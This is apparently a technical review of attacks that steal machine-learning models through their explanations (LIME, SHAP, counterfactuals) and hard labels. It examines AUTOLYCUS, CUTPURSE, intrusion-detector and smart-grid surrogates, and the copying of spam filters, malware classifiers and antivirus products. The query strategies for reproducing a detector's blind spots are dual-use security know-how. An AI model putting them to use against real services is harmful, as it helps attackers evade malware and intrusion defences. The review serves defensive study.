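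TRA loses its guarantee altogether when the counterfactual search is approximate. The attacker can correct a misplaced threshold by searching with hard labels, as in the linear case, but he can't tell when the search has missed a counterfactual. If it finds none in a box, he labels the whole box with a single class. His copy would then be wrong in any small region of the other class that the search missed.

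Such an error may hardly affect fidelity. A pocket that fills 0.3% of the input space would contain about nine of the 3,000 random inputs that Khouna and colleagues used to measure fidelity, and the score would still round to 100%. This is irrelevant to a thief who wants to get loan decisions cheaply, but an attacker studying a malware detector might be looking for that pocket, the few malicious files that the detector lets through.

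## What LIME and SHAP scores add to an extraction attack

An attacker usually learns less from feature-importance scores than from a gradient or a counterfactual. The applicant refused by the invented lender had SHAP scores of −1.0 for income and +0.6 for debt. The attacker learns that income mattered more than debt, but not that the decision would change at an income of £45,000, which a counterfactual would reveal. The scores also don't show whether raising or lowering a feature would help, since debt has a positive score even though more debt would hurt the application.

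Another problem with LIME is that its simple local model may disagree with the target. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tests attackers who reuse explanations as prediction rules inside the surrogate. This makes sense only if the explanations always agree with the target. LIME's explanations may not, so they can only help the attacker choose better queries.

Commercial services do offer these explanations, though. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) names Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Google among the companies whose machine-learning platforms use LIME or SHAP.

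### How AUTOLYCUS chooses its queries

The AUTOLYCUS attack mainly targets models simple enough for a person to read, such as decision trees and logistic regressions, when the owner keeps them hidden. The attacker knows the type of model, the class names and the range of each feature, and holds a few example inputs for each class. He then proceeds as follows:

1. Send an input, and receive its label and explanation.
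2. Pick the three features with the highest importance.
3. Create new inputs by changing those features, one at a time or all together.
4. Put the new inputs in a queue and repeat, with a cap on the number of inputs per class, until the query budget runs out.
5. Train a surrogate of the target's type on all the labelled inputs.

How far to move a feature depends on whether the explanation comes from LIME or SHAP. By default, LIME sorts each numerical feature into bins and assigns weights to the bins, so the lender's customer might read that an income between £28,000 and £36,000 counted against approval. AUTOLYCUS moves the feature just past the edge of its bin. In the paper's example, from a dataset that matches soil and weather measurements to suitable crops, the attacker lowers the humidity from 91.71 to 88.49. SHAP provides no bin edges, so the attacker has to choose the step size, for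 instance the feature's standard deviation. Oksuz and colleagues call this "semi-blind" querying.

They tested the attack on six datasets, with 100 queries for the two smallest and generally 1,000 for the others. These are some of the best results, next to published query counts for exact extraction without explanations:

| Dataset and target | AUTOLYCUS queries | Fidelity | Queries for an exact copy |
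|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, decision tree | 10, with LIME | 100% | 246 |
| Iris, logistic regression | 100, with LIME | 100% | 644 |
| Adult Income, logistic regression | 1,000, with SHAP | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult Income, decision tree | 1,000, with SHAP | 93.7% | 18,323 |

The 100% fidelity on Iris is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set is 15% of 150 flowers, or about 22. The Adult Income comparison is also between an approximate copy of the tree and an exact one. In their later survey, Oksuz and colleagues describe the attack more modestly, as reaching high similarity in several low-complexity settings.

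LIME usually helped attackers more than SHAP did. On Nursery, a dataset of applications to nursery schools, fidelity was around 91% with LIME and 81% with SHAP, even though the SHAP attacker started with five examples per class and the LIME attacker with one. Changing too few features also limited the attack. For logistic regression on Adult Income, surrogates reached at most 77% fidelity when the attacker explored only the top feature, and 95% with five.

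Oksuz and colleagues conclude that AUTOLYCUS is useless on images if the service explains individual pixels, and that image attacks need explanations of whole regions. Individual pixels all have about the same importance, so ranking them doesn't help the attacker choose which to change. Image classifiers also respond to groups of pixels.

None of these comparisons shows whether the explanations caused the successes. AUTOLYCUS also spreads its inputs around known examples and balances the classes, and those steps could produce a good surrogate even without explanations.

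### Ranked features against random ones

Magara and colleagues ran the missing control, keeping the AUTOLYCUS procedure but picking the features to change at random instead of by importance. They used five of the original datasets and replaced Iris with Pendigits, which describes handwritten digits by the position of the pen. On each of the six datasets, they attacked logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest-neighbour, decision tree and random forest models. For each of the 30 combinations of dataset and model type, they trained ten targets on different splits of the data.

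Ranking by SHAP scores changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points on average (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and ranking by LIME scores changed it by −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18). An attacker who ignored the ranking would therefore have done just as well overall.

The average combines large gains and large losses. On the Mushroom dataset, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for the decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression. The losses may occur because an attacker who keeps changing the same few features learns little about the others, as in the test that explored only the top feature.

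The gains on Mushroom look real, since both the tree and the forest gained 5 to 10 points with either LIME or SHAP rankings. A tree can probably classify mushrooms using only a few of their 21 features, and knowing which ones saves the attacker many wasted queries. Magara and colleagues found no rule that predicts which targets will show a gain. Security classifiers that rely on a few of many yes-or-no features could resemble this case, so the average gain of roughly zero may not apply to them.

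### Where LIME's bin edges come from

The bin edges, unlike the ranking, helped a lot on some datasets. Magara and colleagues compared moving a feature to one unit past its bin edge with moving it one unit from its current value. Using the edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 15 to 41 points on Crop.

For example, suppose the lender's LIME tool holds five past applicants as background data, with incomes of 20, 28, 36, 44 and 72 thousand pounds. By default, LIME puts its edges at the quartiles, the values that divide the data into four equal parts. Here they are 28, 36 and 44 thousand pounds.

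The refused applicant's income of £30,000 falls in the bin from £28,000 to £36,000. The attacker raises the income to £37,000, which is £1,000 past the bin's upper edge, and the lender still refuses. The next bin ends at £44,000, so the attacker tries £45,000, and the lender approves. This crosses the decision boundary in two steps, whereas reaching £45,000 in steps of £1,000 would have taken fifteen.

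The decision does not change at any of the three edges. They depend only on the background data, so they would stay the same if the lender replaced its model. An attacker who knows the incomes of five other applicants (19, 27, 37, 45 and 66) can calculate his own edges at 27, 37 and 45. Using these, he moves from 30 to 38 and then to 46, which the lender also approves.

Magara and colleagues tested this substitution on the twelve combinations where edges had clearly helped. The attacker's own edges worked slightly better than the service's, by 0.71 points on average, with an interval that just includes zero. The attacker also needed little data. For logistic regression on Crop, edges calculated from one example per class raised fidelity by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. Logistic regression on Pendigits needed more data. One example per class raised fidelity by 12.9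 points and two raised it by 15.4, compared with 18.6 for the service's edges.

In the AUTOLYCUS paper, Oksuz and colleagues added moderate noise to LIME's edges as a defence, but the attack improved because the noise made the queries more varied. This also suggests that the exact position of an edge gives the attacker little important information about the target.

LIME can also choose its edges using class labels, which could reveal more about the model. The attacker reproduced these edges too, using the target's predictions on two examples per class. Results with the service's edges ranged from 2.7 points worse to 3.7 points better than with the attacker's, and neither set was consistently better.

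The size of the original gain depends partly on the comparison. A step of one unit is tiny for a feature with a range of a hundred, so any method that took larger steps might have helped. A control with larger steps would show how much of the 41 points came from the edges themselves.

The service's edges did have an advantage when the attacker's data was badly incomplete. When Magara and colleagues gave him examples from only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges did better than his own in all eight combinations they tested, by 5.4 points on average. With 11 crops or 7 digits, the advantage was only 1.2 points. In the lender example, an attacker with similarly incomplete data might know only applicants who earn less than £25,000. All his edges would lie below that income, and none would help him move the £30,000 applicant toward approval.

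By the definition of marginal leakage, the explanation does leak information here, but about the spread of the background data rather than the model. That information made up for only a small part of what the attacker lacked. Under the severe restriction, he lost 20.2 points from having examples of too few classes alone, and 1.3 points from calculating the edges from those few classes.

### An attack that makes no explanation calls

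Magara and colleagues used these findings to build an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that never asks for an explanation. It first mixes and alters the attacker's examples to create varied inputs, then takes pairs of examples with different predicted classes and searches between them for the decision boundary. It spends the rest of its budget on an AUTOLYCUS-style search with random features and the attacker's own bin edges. They compared it with four simpler attacks at the same budgets:

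| Attack | What it takes from the explanation | Mean fidelity, 30 combinations | Crop, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | Nothing | 68.8% | 38.9% |
| LIME ranking, no edges | Ranking | 69.6% | 39.5% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Ranking and edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Random features, attacker's edges | Nothing | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| CUTPURSE | Nothing | 80.1% | 91.6% |

On the four datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points and beat by 16.3 points an attack that used LIME's ranking but no edges. Part of its lead over AUTOLYCUS came from a different step size. When both attacks used the same step rule, the lead was 4.0 or 5.5 points, depending on the rule.

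On the two categorical datasets, CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS. Its fidelity for the nearest-neighbour model on Nursery was 71.0%, compared with 81.5% for AUTOLYCUS. Quartiles are meaningless for categories such as mushroom colour, because the numbers assigned to the colours are arbitrary. CUTPURSE can also do worse when it has only 100 queries, since its first two stages may use 55 of them.

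These results hold for default LIME and SHAP on tabular data. The service returned probabilities. The attacker trained a surrogate from the same model family as the target and, except in the restricted tests, started with realistic examples of every class. The attack seems to use the probabilities only to discard uncertain inputs in its first stage, so it would probably still work if the service returned only hard labels.

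For logistic regression, however, exact probabilities allow a much better attack than any in the table. The Breast Cancer dataset has 30 features, so the algebra from the lender example would recover a logistic regression trained on it from 31 well-chosen queries. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE reached 78.0% fidelity and AUTOLYCUS 62.6%. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing queries, but doesn't measure the best an attacker could do without explanations.

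### Using the scores themselves

In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) describe feature importance as a side channel, an unintended source of information. Their attacker trained a neural network to match the target's explanations as well as its predictions. They report large savings in queries, which seems to contradict the results above, but their attacker knew the target's architecture and held part of its training data.

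On CIFAR-10, an attacker using only the target's predictions needed 10,000 queries to make a copy 25 percentage points less accurate than the target. Gradient explanations cut the queries needed for a copy of that quality by 84%. On MNIST, LIME explanations produced a copy about as accurate as the target with 1,000 queries, about 90% fewer than with predictions alone. On chest X-rays and motion-sensor data, most explanations made little difference, and some made the copy worse. Only Grad-CAM helped on the X-rays, reducing the accuracy gap between copy and target from 42 points to 30.

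Quan and colleagues link these failures to the size of the explanation values. The motion-sensor gradients were close to zero, which they attribute to overfitting. Gradients that small contribute almost nothing to the training loss, so rescaling them first might have improved the attack. They call the savings "large" in the abstract and "modest" in the conclusion, and "modest" fits the four datasets better.

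The two papers test different uses of an explanation, so their results don't conflict. Magara and colleagues use importance scores only to decide which features to change. Quan and colleagues train the surrogate on the numbers in the explanation, mostly with gradient-based methods and neural networks. In their LIME attack, the surrogate learns from the predictions of LIME's local model, so a single request gives it information from many evaluations of the target. Quan and colleagues also measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so the sizes of the effects in the two papers aren't comparable.

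SHAP scores can likewise reveal much more than a ranking. Suppose the lender also explains its decision on an applicant with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £10,000. SHAP gives this applicant +1.0 for income and −0.4 for debt. The first applicant, with £30,000 and £5,000, had −1.0 and +0.6. Dividing the differences in the scores by the differences in the features gives

$$\frac{1.0-(-1.0)}{50-30}=0.1, \qquad \frac{-0.4-0.6}{10-5}=-0.2$$

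These are the lender's hidden weights. The unknown averages in the SHAP formula cancel out, and either applicant's probability then supplies the constant. The same calculation would recover a linear model with 40 features from two explained queries, whereas an attacker with only probabilities needs 41. It works only if the service explains the model's raw score instead of the probability, treats the features as independent and doesn't round much. AUTOLYCUS doesn't exploit this leak because it uses SHAP scores only to rank features, and Magara and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover other uses of the scores.

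## Explanation-based extraction tested on a network intrusion detector

Most of the targets in the experiments so far classified photographs, crops or borrowers. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021), in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity*, attacked a network intrusion detector, a model that monitors network connections and raises an alarm when one looks malicious. Analysts are reluctant to act on alarms they don't understand, so vendors have good reason to add explanations. In a webinar about the paper, the Signal Processing Society's *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity* (2023), Kuppa and Le-Khac argue that research on explanations had focused on improving them, attacking them and defining their properties, and had overlooked the new opportunities they give attackers.

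### The detector and the attack

The target combined an autoencoder with a random forest. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them. If it is trained on normal traffic, it reconstructs normal connections well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

Suppose normal connections on a network receive ten times as much data as they send. An autoencoder could then store only the kilobytes sent and multiply by ten to rebuild the kilobytes received. A connection that sends 2 kB and receives 20 kB comes back unchanged. If an intruder copies files out, sending 20 kB and receiving 2 kB, the closest the autoencoder can get is about 0.4 kB sent and 4 kB received, a distance of 19.7 from the original.

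If this detector tolerates errors of up to 5, the nearest connection it accepts is about (5.4, 3.5). Reaching it requires sending 14.6 kB less and receiving 1.5 kB more, the same 10-to-1 ratio that describes normal traffic. A counterfactual for an anomaly detector can therefore reveal what the detector considers normal, as well as a point on the decision boundary.

The real target was more complicated because it was a random forest, which has a jagged boundary. Kuppa and Le-Khac also generated their counterfactuals with the DiCE library, which doesn't guarantee the nearest one. Their attacker therefore trains a surrogate instead of calculating the model. The attacker can't see the target's parameters but receives a prediction and a counterfactual for each query. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the attack uses the counterfactuals to extend the attacker's data across the classes and combines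 them with distillation.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Suppose the target gives two connections attack probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55. Both have the hard label "attack", but the second is much closer to the boundary. If $p$ is the target's probability and $\hat p$ the surrogate's, a standard distillation loss is

$$-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

For the second connection, this loss is smallest when $\hat p$ is also 0.55, so the surrogate learns the attack probability the target assigns to each connection. With hard labels, training would push the surrogate's probabilities for both connections toward 1.

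The attacker works with records that summarise each connection by features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. He can add a counterfactual record to his training set without working out how to produce real traffic that matches it, which an intruder using the record to get past the detector would have to do.

### The reported accuracies

The traffic came from CICIDS2017, a public dataset that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days on a test network, with staged attacks such as password guessing and denial of service. Kuppa and Le-Khac compared their attack with two others that use no counterfactuals:

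| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target | 98.02% |
| Surrogate from counterfactuals and distillation | 93.54% |
| Surrogate from KnockoffNets | 78.91% |
| Surrogate from knowledge distillation alone | 53.89% |

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced the KnockoffNets attack on image classifiers in 2019. The attacker sends the target a large collection of images, which may be unrelated to the target's task, and trains a surrogate on the predictions.

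The counterfactual attack came within 4.5 points of the target and beat KnockoffNets by 14.6 points. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, a survey from 2024, accordingly lists it among the paper's "four successful black-box attacks". (The paper also tests a defence based on noise, which a later section covers.)

### How much the counterfactuals contributed

The run with distillation alone is the closest to a control, since the main attack also uses distillation. Compared with that run, the marginal leakage would be 39.7 points, a figure that is hard to believe because the baselines did so badly.

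About 80% of the connections in CICIDS2017 are benign. If the test data had the same mix, a surrogate that labeled every connection benign would have been about 80% accurate, better than either baseline. If it was evenly split between attacks and benign connections, KnockoffNets learned something useful, but distillation alone was still barely better than random guessing. Prediction-only attacks in earlier sections copied many other models well, so unsuitable queries or training settings probably explain part of the failure.

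Counterfactuals also change the size and class balance of the training set, which has little to do with what they reveal about the boundary. Suppose the attacker draws 1,000 connections with the dataset's usual mix, and the target labels 800 as benign and 200 as attacks. If he adds one counterfactual for each, he has 1,000 of each class, with twice as many records and five times as many attacks as before. As in the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, an attacker could have corrected the imbalance without explanations.

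The number of times each attack queries the target matters even more. Each counterfactual run made about 130 internal calls to the target, so 1,000 counterfactuals would take about 130,000 calls. If the service runs DiCE, it makes those calls itself and the attacker sends only 1,000 requests. Oksuz and colleagues classify the attack this way, and in that setting it does reduce the number of queries the attacker has to send.

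But an attacker could also run DiCE himself, since the library is public and can search for counterfactuals using only a model's predictions. He would then have to make all 130,000 calls himself, but switching off the service's explanations wouldn't stop him. If he already had examples of both classes, he could also use 130 predictions to find about thirteen boundary points by binary search, at ten queries each. A comparison that gives a prediction-only attacker one call for every 130 that the counterfactual attack uses would make explanations look much more revealing than they are.

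A convincing test would need several more runs with the same surrogate architecture and training settings. One would use the same number of labelled connections, balanced between the classes but without counterfactuals. Another would give a prediction-only attacker 130 calls for each counterfactual the main attack requests. If the surrogate fell well short of 93.54% in both, the difference could be attributed to the counterfactuals. Counterfactuals might do better in such a test than the LIME and SHAP explanations that Magara and colleagues examined, but the intrusion-detection experiment can't show whether they would.

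The controlled comparisons by Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit is real, but they included no network traffic, so they don't show how large it would be for an intrusion detector.

### Accuracy doesn't show whether the copy is faithful

The table reports accuracy, but fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to find the detector's blind spots. If both accuracies come from the same test set, they limit how high or low the fidelity can be. Out of 10,000 connections, the target misclassifies 198 and the surrogate 646.

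If the surrogate repeats all 198 of the target's mistakes and adds 448 of its own, the two models disagree on 448 connections and fidelity is 95.5%. If they never make a mistake on the same connection, they disagree on 844 and fidelity is 91.6%. The range is narrow, but the difference matters greatly to an intruder because the surrogate shares all of the target's blind spots at the high end and none at the low end.

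Overall accuracy also does not show which kind of error the surrogate makes. With the dataset's usual mix, about 2,000 of the 10,000 connections are attacks. The surrogate's 646 errors could all be missed attacks, nearly a third of the total, or they could all be false alarms on benign traffic.

The target's accuracy is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists it as 92.27%. If that figure belongs to the model in the extraction experiment, the surrogate was 1.3 points more accurate than the model it copied, and its fidelity could be anywhere from 85.8% to 98.7%. A surrogate can be more accurate than its target, for example when it smooths over some of the target's errors, but that would change the meaning of the result. The two tables may instead describe different versions of the detector or different test data.

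### One dataset with known errors

The experiment depends entirely on CICIDS2017, which has serious faults. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found problems in how the dataset's creators generated the traffic, divided it into connections, calculated the features and assigned the labels. To correct these problems, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

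Wrong labels distort the accuracies in the table directly. Fidelity doesn't depend on the true labels, which is another reason to prefer it here.

The faults could still affect how easy the target is to copy. If a processing error leaves a telltale value in one feature of most attack records, both the target and the surrogate can learn to rely on that feature. A high score would then mean that the attacker had copied a simple shortcut, and a detector trained on cleaner data might be harder to extract. Repeating the experiment on the corrected dataset would show whether this happened.

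Published accounts also differ on what the attack was tested on. The original paper tested extraction on only one detector, an autoencoder with a random forest. A table by Oksuz and colleagues lists the targets as gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, but the original paper used those models in a separate experiment on poisoning training data.

### A smart-grid detector without released explanations

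A later study resembles a second test of explanation-based extraction. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) built a surrogate of an intrusion detector for electrical substations. The detector monitors S7Comm, the protocol Siemens industrial controllers use to communicate, for replay attacks, in which an intruder records valid messages and sends them again.

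The target is a random forest with over 200 features. Each input summarises one minute of traffic, and the features are the number of packets, their average length and how often packets end in particular 15-byte sequences. The data contain 773 minutes of normal traffic and 1,284 minutes with replay attacks. The detector was trained on 70% of the data and was 98.86% accurate on the rest, making about seven errors in 617 test minutes. Attacks are far more common in this dataset than on a real network, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been right about 62% of the time.

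The attacker never receives a prediction from the model. Sánchez Collado assumes the attacker can intercept traffic between a solar panel's controller and its master station and knows, perhaps from an insider, how the detector calculates its features. The attacker replays harmless messages and watches for an incident response, such as a server restarting. He labels that minute an attack if he sees a response and normal if he doesn't. He then trains a small neural network on these labels for 50 epochs (passes through the data).

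This is a hard-label attack with a very slow interface. At one label a minute, an attacker would need about 34 hours to collect as many examples as the detector's own dataset contains. The labels may also be wrong, since an operator might ignore a genuine alarm or restart a server for some other reason. The dissertation simulates the labelling, so it doesn't show how often labels would be wrong in a working substation.

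The attacker uses explanations only after finishing the surrogate. He applies SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers to the input features. He then combines the three rankings by awarding points for each position. In a list of five, for example, first place earns five points and third place earns three, so a feature that two methods rank first and the other ranks third scores 13. The number of packets per minute scored highest, followed by several of the packet endings.

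These rankings describe the surrogate, so they apply to the target only to the extent that the surrogate copies it well. Sánchez Collado reports neither the surrogate's accuracy nor its fidelity. The results table in that part of the dissertation measures how much a later attack damaged the detector, not how closely the surrogate matched it.

The marginal leakage from explanations was zero in this extraction, because the attacker would have trained exactly the same surrogate without them. Yet the dissertation concludes that explanation outputs "reduce attacker uncertainty during surrogate model training" and so speed up model stealing. The experiment can't support this conclusion because it didn't compare runs with and without explanations. It does show a plausible way to get labels from a detector that has no public interface, and a use for explanations once the attacker has a copy.

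A second experiment in the dissertation is also called "model stealing", but the intruder already has the model's files and doesn't reconstruct anything from the model's answers. He hides the parameters in the least significant bits of images that the detector makes from network traffic, and smuggles them out when the organisation shares those images.

Testing the claim about explanations would require the smart-grid detector to return something like SHAP scores with each alarm. The attacker could then train two surrogates on the same minutes of traffic, one using only the labels and the other using the labels and scores, and compare how often each agrees with the target on normal and attack traffic. The detector is a random forest with a few hundred features, small enough that the experiment would take fairly little compute.

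## Copying spam filters and malware detectors without explanations

Research on attacking security classifiers through queries alone is much older than the intrusion-detector experiment. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who sends messages to a test account behind a filter and sees which ones arrive. Each query returns a hard label. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and he has no use for a copy of the whole filter. He wants the cheapest change to his advertisement that gets it delivered:

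$$\min_{z}\; \sum_i a_i\,|z_i - x_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) = \text{legitimate}$$

Here $x$ is the original advertisement, $z$ is an altered version, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$. Deleting the product's name, for instance, has a higher cost for the spammer than deleting most other words. A counterfactual explanation solves the same problem, with distance in place of cost. Twelve years before Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations, Lowd and Meek in effect asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a counterfactual when the service doesn't provide one.

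### What hard labels reveal about a linear filter

Hard labels are enough to measure the weights of a linear model if its features can take any value. The attacker uses binary search to find a point on the decision boundary. For the invented lender, that point might be an income of £45,000 and a debt of £5,000. He lowers the income by £1,000, gets a refusal, then searches for the debt at which the lender approves again, which is £4,500. A £500 cut in debt makes up for £1,000 of lost income, so debt has twice the weight of income and the opposite sign.

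Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find every weight this way to any chosen precision, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially. The easiest change for the attacker is then to alter a single feature, the one with the largest weight relative to how hard it is to change.

Spam filters are harder to measure because their features are usually words, which are either present or absent, so the attacker can't change a feature gradually to see how close a message is to the threshold. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. For example, if one word has a weight of 0.5 and all the others have whole-number weights, that word matters only in a message whose other weights add up exactly to the threshold. Finding such a message is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

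The spammer can still get a message past the filter without knowing its weights. If every change to his advertisement is equally bad for him, he can use a polynomial number of queries to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from a legitimate message and treats each difference from the advertisement as a change. It undoes changes, or replaces two with one, as long as the filter still passes the message. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would help more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the algorithm could still replace those two with it.

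Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The attacker knew only a list of English words that the filters used. These are the median numbers of queries over 1,000 runs, leaving out runs that failed at the start:

| Words the attacker knows | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 119,000 |
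| 1,000 most common | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 23,000 | 9,000 |

More than half of the messages the attack found cost at most 17% more than the minimum, and none cost over 50% more. The attack failed at the start in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second because it never found a word that changed the filter's answer. The filters were also unusually strict, blocking 10% of legitimate mail.

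A filter that attached the nearest counterfactual to each blocked message would give the spammer a better result with one request instead of 9,000 or more.

Some real filters have revealed more than a hard label. In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected the scores that Proofpoint's email filter wrote into message headers and trained a copy of the filter on them. With such scores, an attacker can tell whether a change to a message helped, even when the filter's decision stays the same. MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the Proofpoint case in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

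### Why 99% fidelity can be worthless

Later research moved from spam to malware and from finding one message to training a surrogate, which raises the question of how to measure the copy. Plain fidelity misleads when alarms are rare, as the surrogate that never raises one showed. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 files, and compare that surrogate with a second one that repeats 80 of the 100 alarms and raises 120 others:

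| Measure | Always "harmless" | Second surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Agreement on the 100 flagged files | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on the 9,900 other files | 100% | 98.8% |
| Average of the two agreements | 50% | 89.4% |

The second surrogate is far more useful to an attacker but has lower fidelity. Reporting the agreement rates for flagged and unflagged files separately shows the difference, as does averaging the two rates.

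Researchers can also compare surrogates at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that a model wrongly flags. Most surrogates produce a score, so a researcher can set the threshold at which, say, 1% of harmless files trigger an alarm, and then measure the surrogate's agreement with the target. This prevents a surrogate from matching more of the target's alarms by flagging more files overall. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a ROC curve, which shows whether a surrogate works only at thresholds that no antivirus company would accept.

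A test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files also removes the advantage of always giving the same answer. But two good detectors will still agree on most files, even if neither is a copy of the other. A surrogate's fidelity is therefore easier to interpret next to the target's accuracy, which is the fidelity an attacker would get by giving every file its true label.

The published figures often allow a more direct check. When there are only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If $e_f$ and $e_{\hat f}$ are the error rates of the target and the surrogate on the same files, the share of files that both get wrong is

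$$b = \frac{e_f + e_{\hat f} - (1 - \text{fidelity})}{2}$$

An attacker doing reconnaissance cares most about the share of the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeats, which is $b/e_f$.

### Malware classifiers

Rigaki (2025) writes in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* that two early attacks built surrogates of malware detectors without regard to the number of queries. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, set stricter conditions. Their attacker sees only "benign" or "malicious", doesn't know which features the target uses, and has a limited set of Windows programs. They also used separate files for training the target, training the surrogate and comparing the two, so the surrogate couldn't score well by memorising shared examples.

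To avoid guessing which features the target uses, the attacker turns each program into a picture whose colours represent the values or randomness of its bytes. The attacker then takes Inception V3, a public network that Google trained to recognise photographs, and retrains only its last layer on the target's outputs.

One target was a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Its surrogate was up to 92% accurate and matched its classifications on nearly 90% of files. The other target was the model supplied with EMBER, a public malware dataset. This model uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees that correct one another's errors, and was 97.8% accurate. Its surrogate was 91% accurate and matched its classifications on 90% of files.

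The photograph classifier did remarkably well, but the copy was not very faithful. The true labels agreed with the EMBER model on 97.8% of files. If all the figures for that model come from the same files, the formula gives $b = (2.2 + 9 - 10)/2 = 0.6$ points, so the surrogate repeated only about a quarter of the target's mistakes. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded.

Rigaki and Garcia got much closer in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (2022). They attacked three public malware classifiers and, in a separate experiment, four commercial antivirus products. For the public classifiers, the attacker knew the 2,381 features the targets used, had about 200,000 files described by those features, and could request 25,000 hard labels.

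The attack uses active learning, in which the surrogate is used to select its own training examples. The attacker first labels a small random sample and trains a surrogate on it. He then queries the target with the files on which the surrogate is least certain, retrains the surrogate, and repeats this for ten rounds. Because he picks from files he already has, he avoids the difficult task of creating new programs that still work.

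Choosing queries well mattered more than making many of them. A surrogate built from gradient-boosted trees reached 90.8% agreement with the target Ember2018 using 25,000 random queries, and 97.3% using 25,000 queries selected for uncertainty. Using labels for all 200,000 files gave only 95.9%.

Rigaki and Garcia also designed a neural surrogate, dualFFNN, which receives each file's true label as an extra input and learns where the target's output differs from that label. The next table shows the best result for each surrogate, with thresholds set to give false-positive rates of 1%, 0.2% and 0.6% for the three targets. The shares of repeated mistakes come from applying the formula to the published accuracies.

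| Target | Agreement of true labels | Tree surrogate: agreement | Tree surrogate: mistakes repeated | dualFFNN: agreement | dualFFNN: mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember2018 | 96.5% | 97.3% | 73% | 97.8% | 47% |
| Sorel-LGB | 98.9% | 98.9% | 86% | 99.1% | 53% |
| Sorel-FFNN | 98.7% | 98.7% | 76% | 98.9% | 53% |

The dualFFNN had the highest agreement with every target, but repeating the true labels it was given would have come within 1.4 points of those figures. The tree surrogate, which was not given the true labels, ranked a close second in agreement but reproduced far more of each target's mistakes. On this evidence, the tree surrogate is the better copy for finding a target's blind spots.

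The same thing happened when the attacker's files came from a different collection than the target's training data. Sorel-LGB was then only 91.2% accurate, even with a false-positive rate of 8%, so it made many more mistakes for a surrogate to copy. The best tree surrogate's agreement with it fell to 96.3%. Rigaki and Garcia describe this drop as a penalty for not having the right data, but the surrogate repeated about 91% of the target's mistakes, a larger share than in any test in the table.

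### Commercial antivirus products

An antivirus product is harder to copy than a single classifier. It may combine machine learning with signatures (known patterns of malicious code) and hand-written rules, and the attacker doesn't know its features or training data. Rigaki and Garcia installed four leading products for home users on virtual machines with no internet connection. They had each product scan files without running them, and limited the attacker to 4,000 queries.

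Surrogates trained only on the products' answers did much worse than before. Rigaki and Garcia improved them by adding a large public collection of labelled files, which the attacker never sent to the product. This method, FFNN-TL, gives more weight to the product's answers than to the public labels. The table shows agreement at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Product | True labels | Best tree surrogate, product's answers only | Best FFNN-TL surrogate |
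|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 98.2% | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| AV2 | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| AV3 | 99.5% | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| AV4 | 96.9% | 90.4% | 96.9% |

About 70% of these test files were malware that the products detected, so a surrogate that labeled every file malicious would have agreed with the products on about 70% of them. The surrogates clearly learned more than that. But for three of the four products, the true labels agreed with the product more often than the best surrogate did, and for AV4 the two agreed with it almost equally often.

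By the formula, the best FFNN-TL surrogate repeated almost none of AV1's mistakes and about a third of AV4's. AV2 made too few mistakes for the calculation to be meaningful. The surrogate seems to have learned mainly to recognise malware, with the help of the public labels, and only partly to imitate the product. The surrogates were also more prone to false alarms. AV1 flagged none of the 12,130 harmless test files, whereas a surrogate with a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 121.

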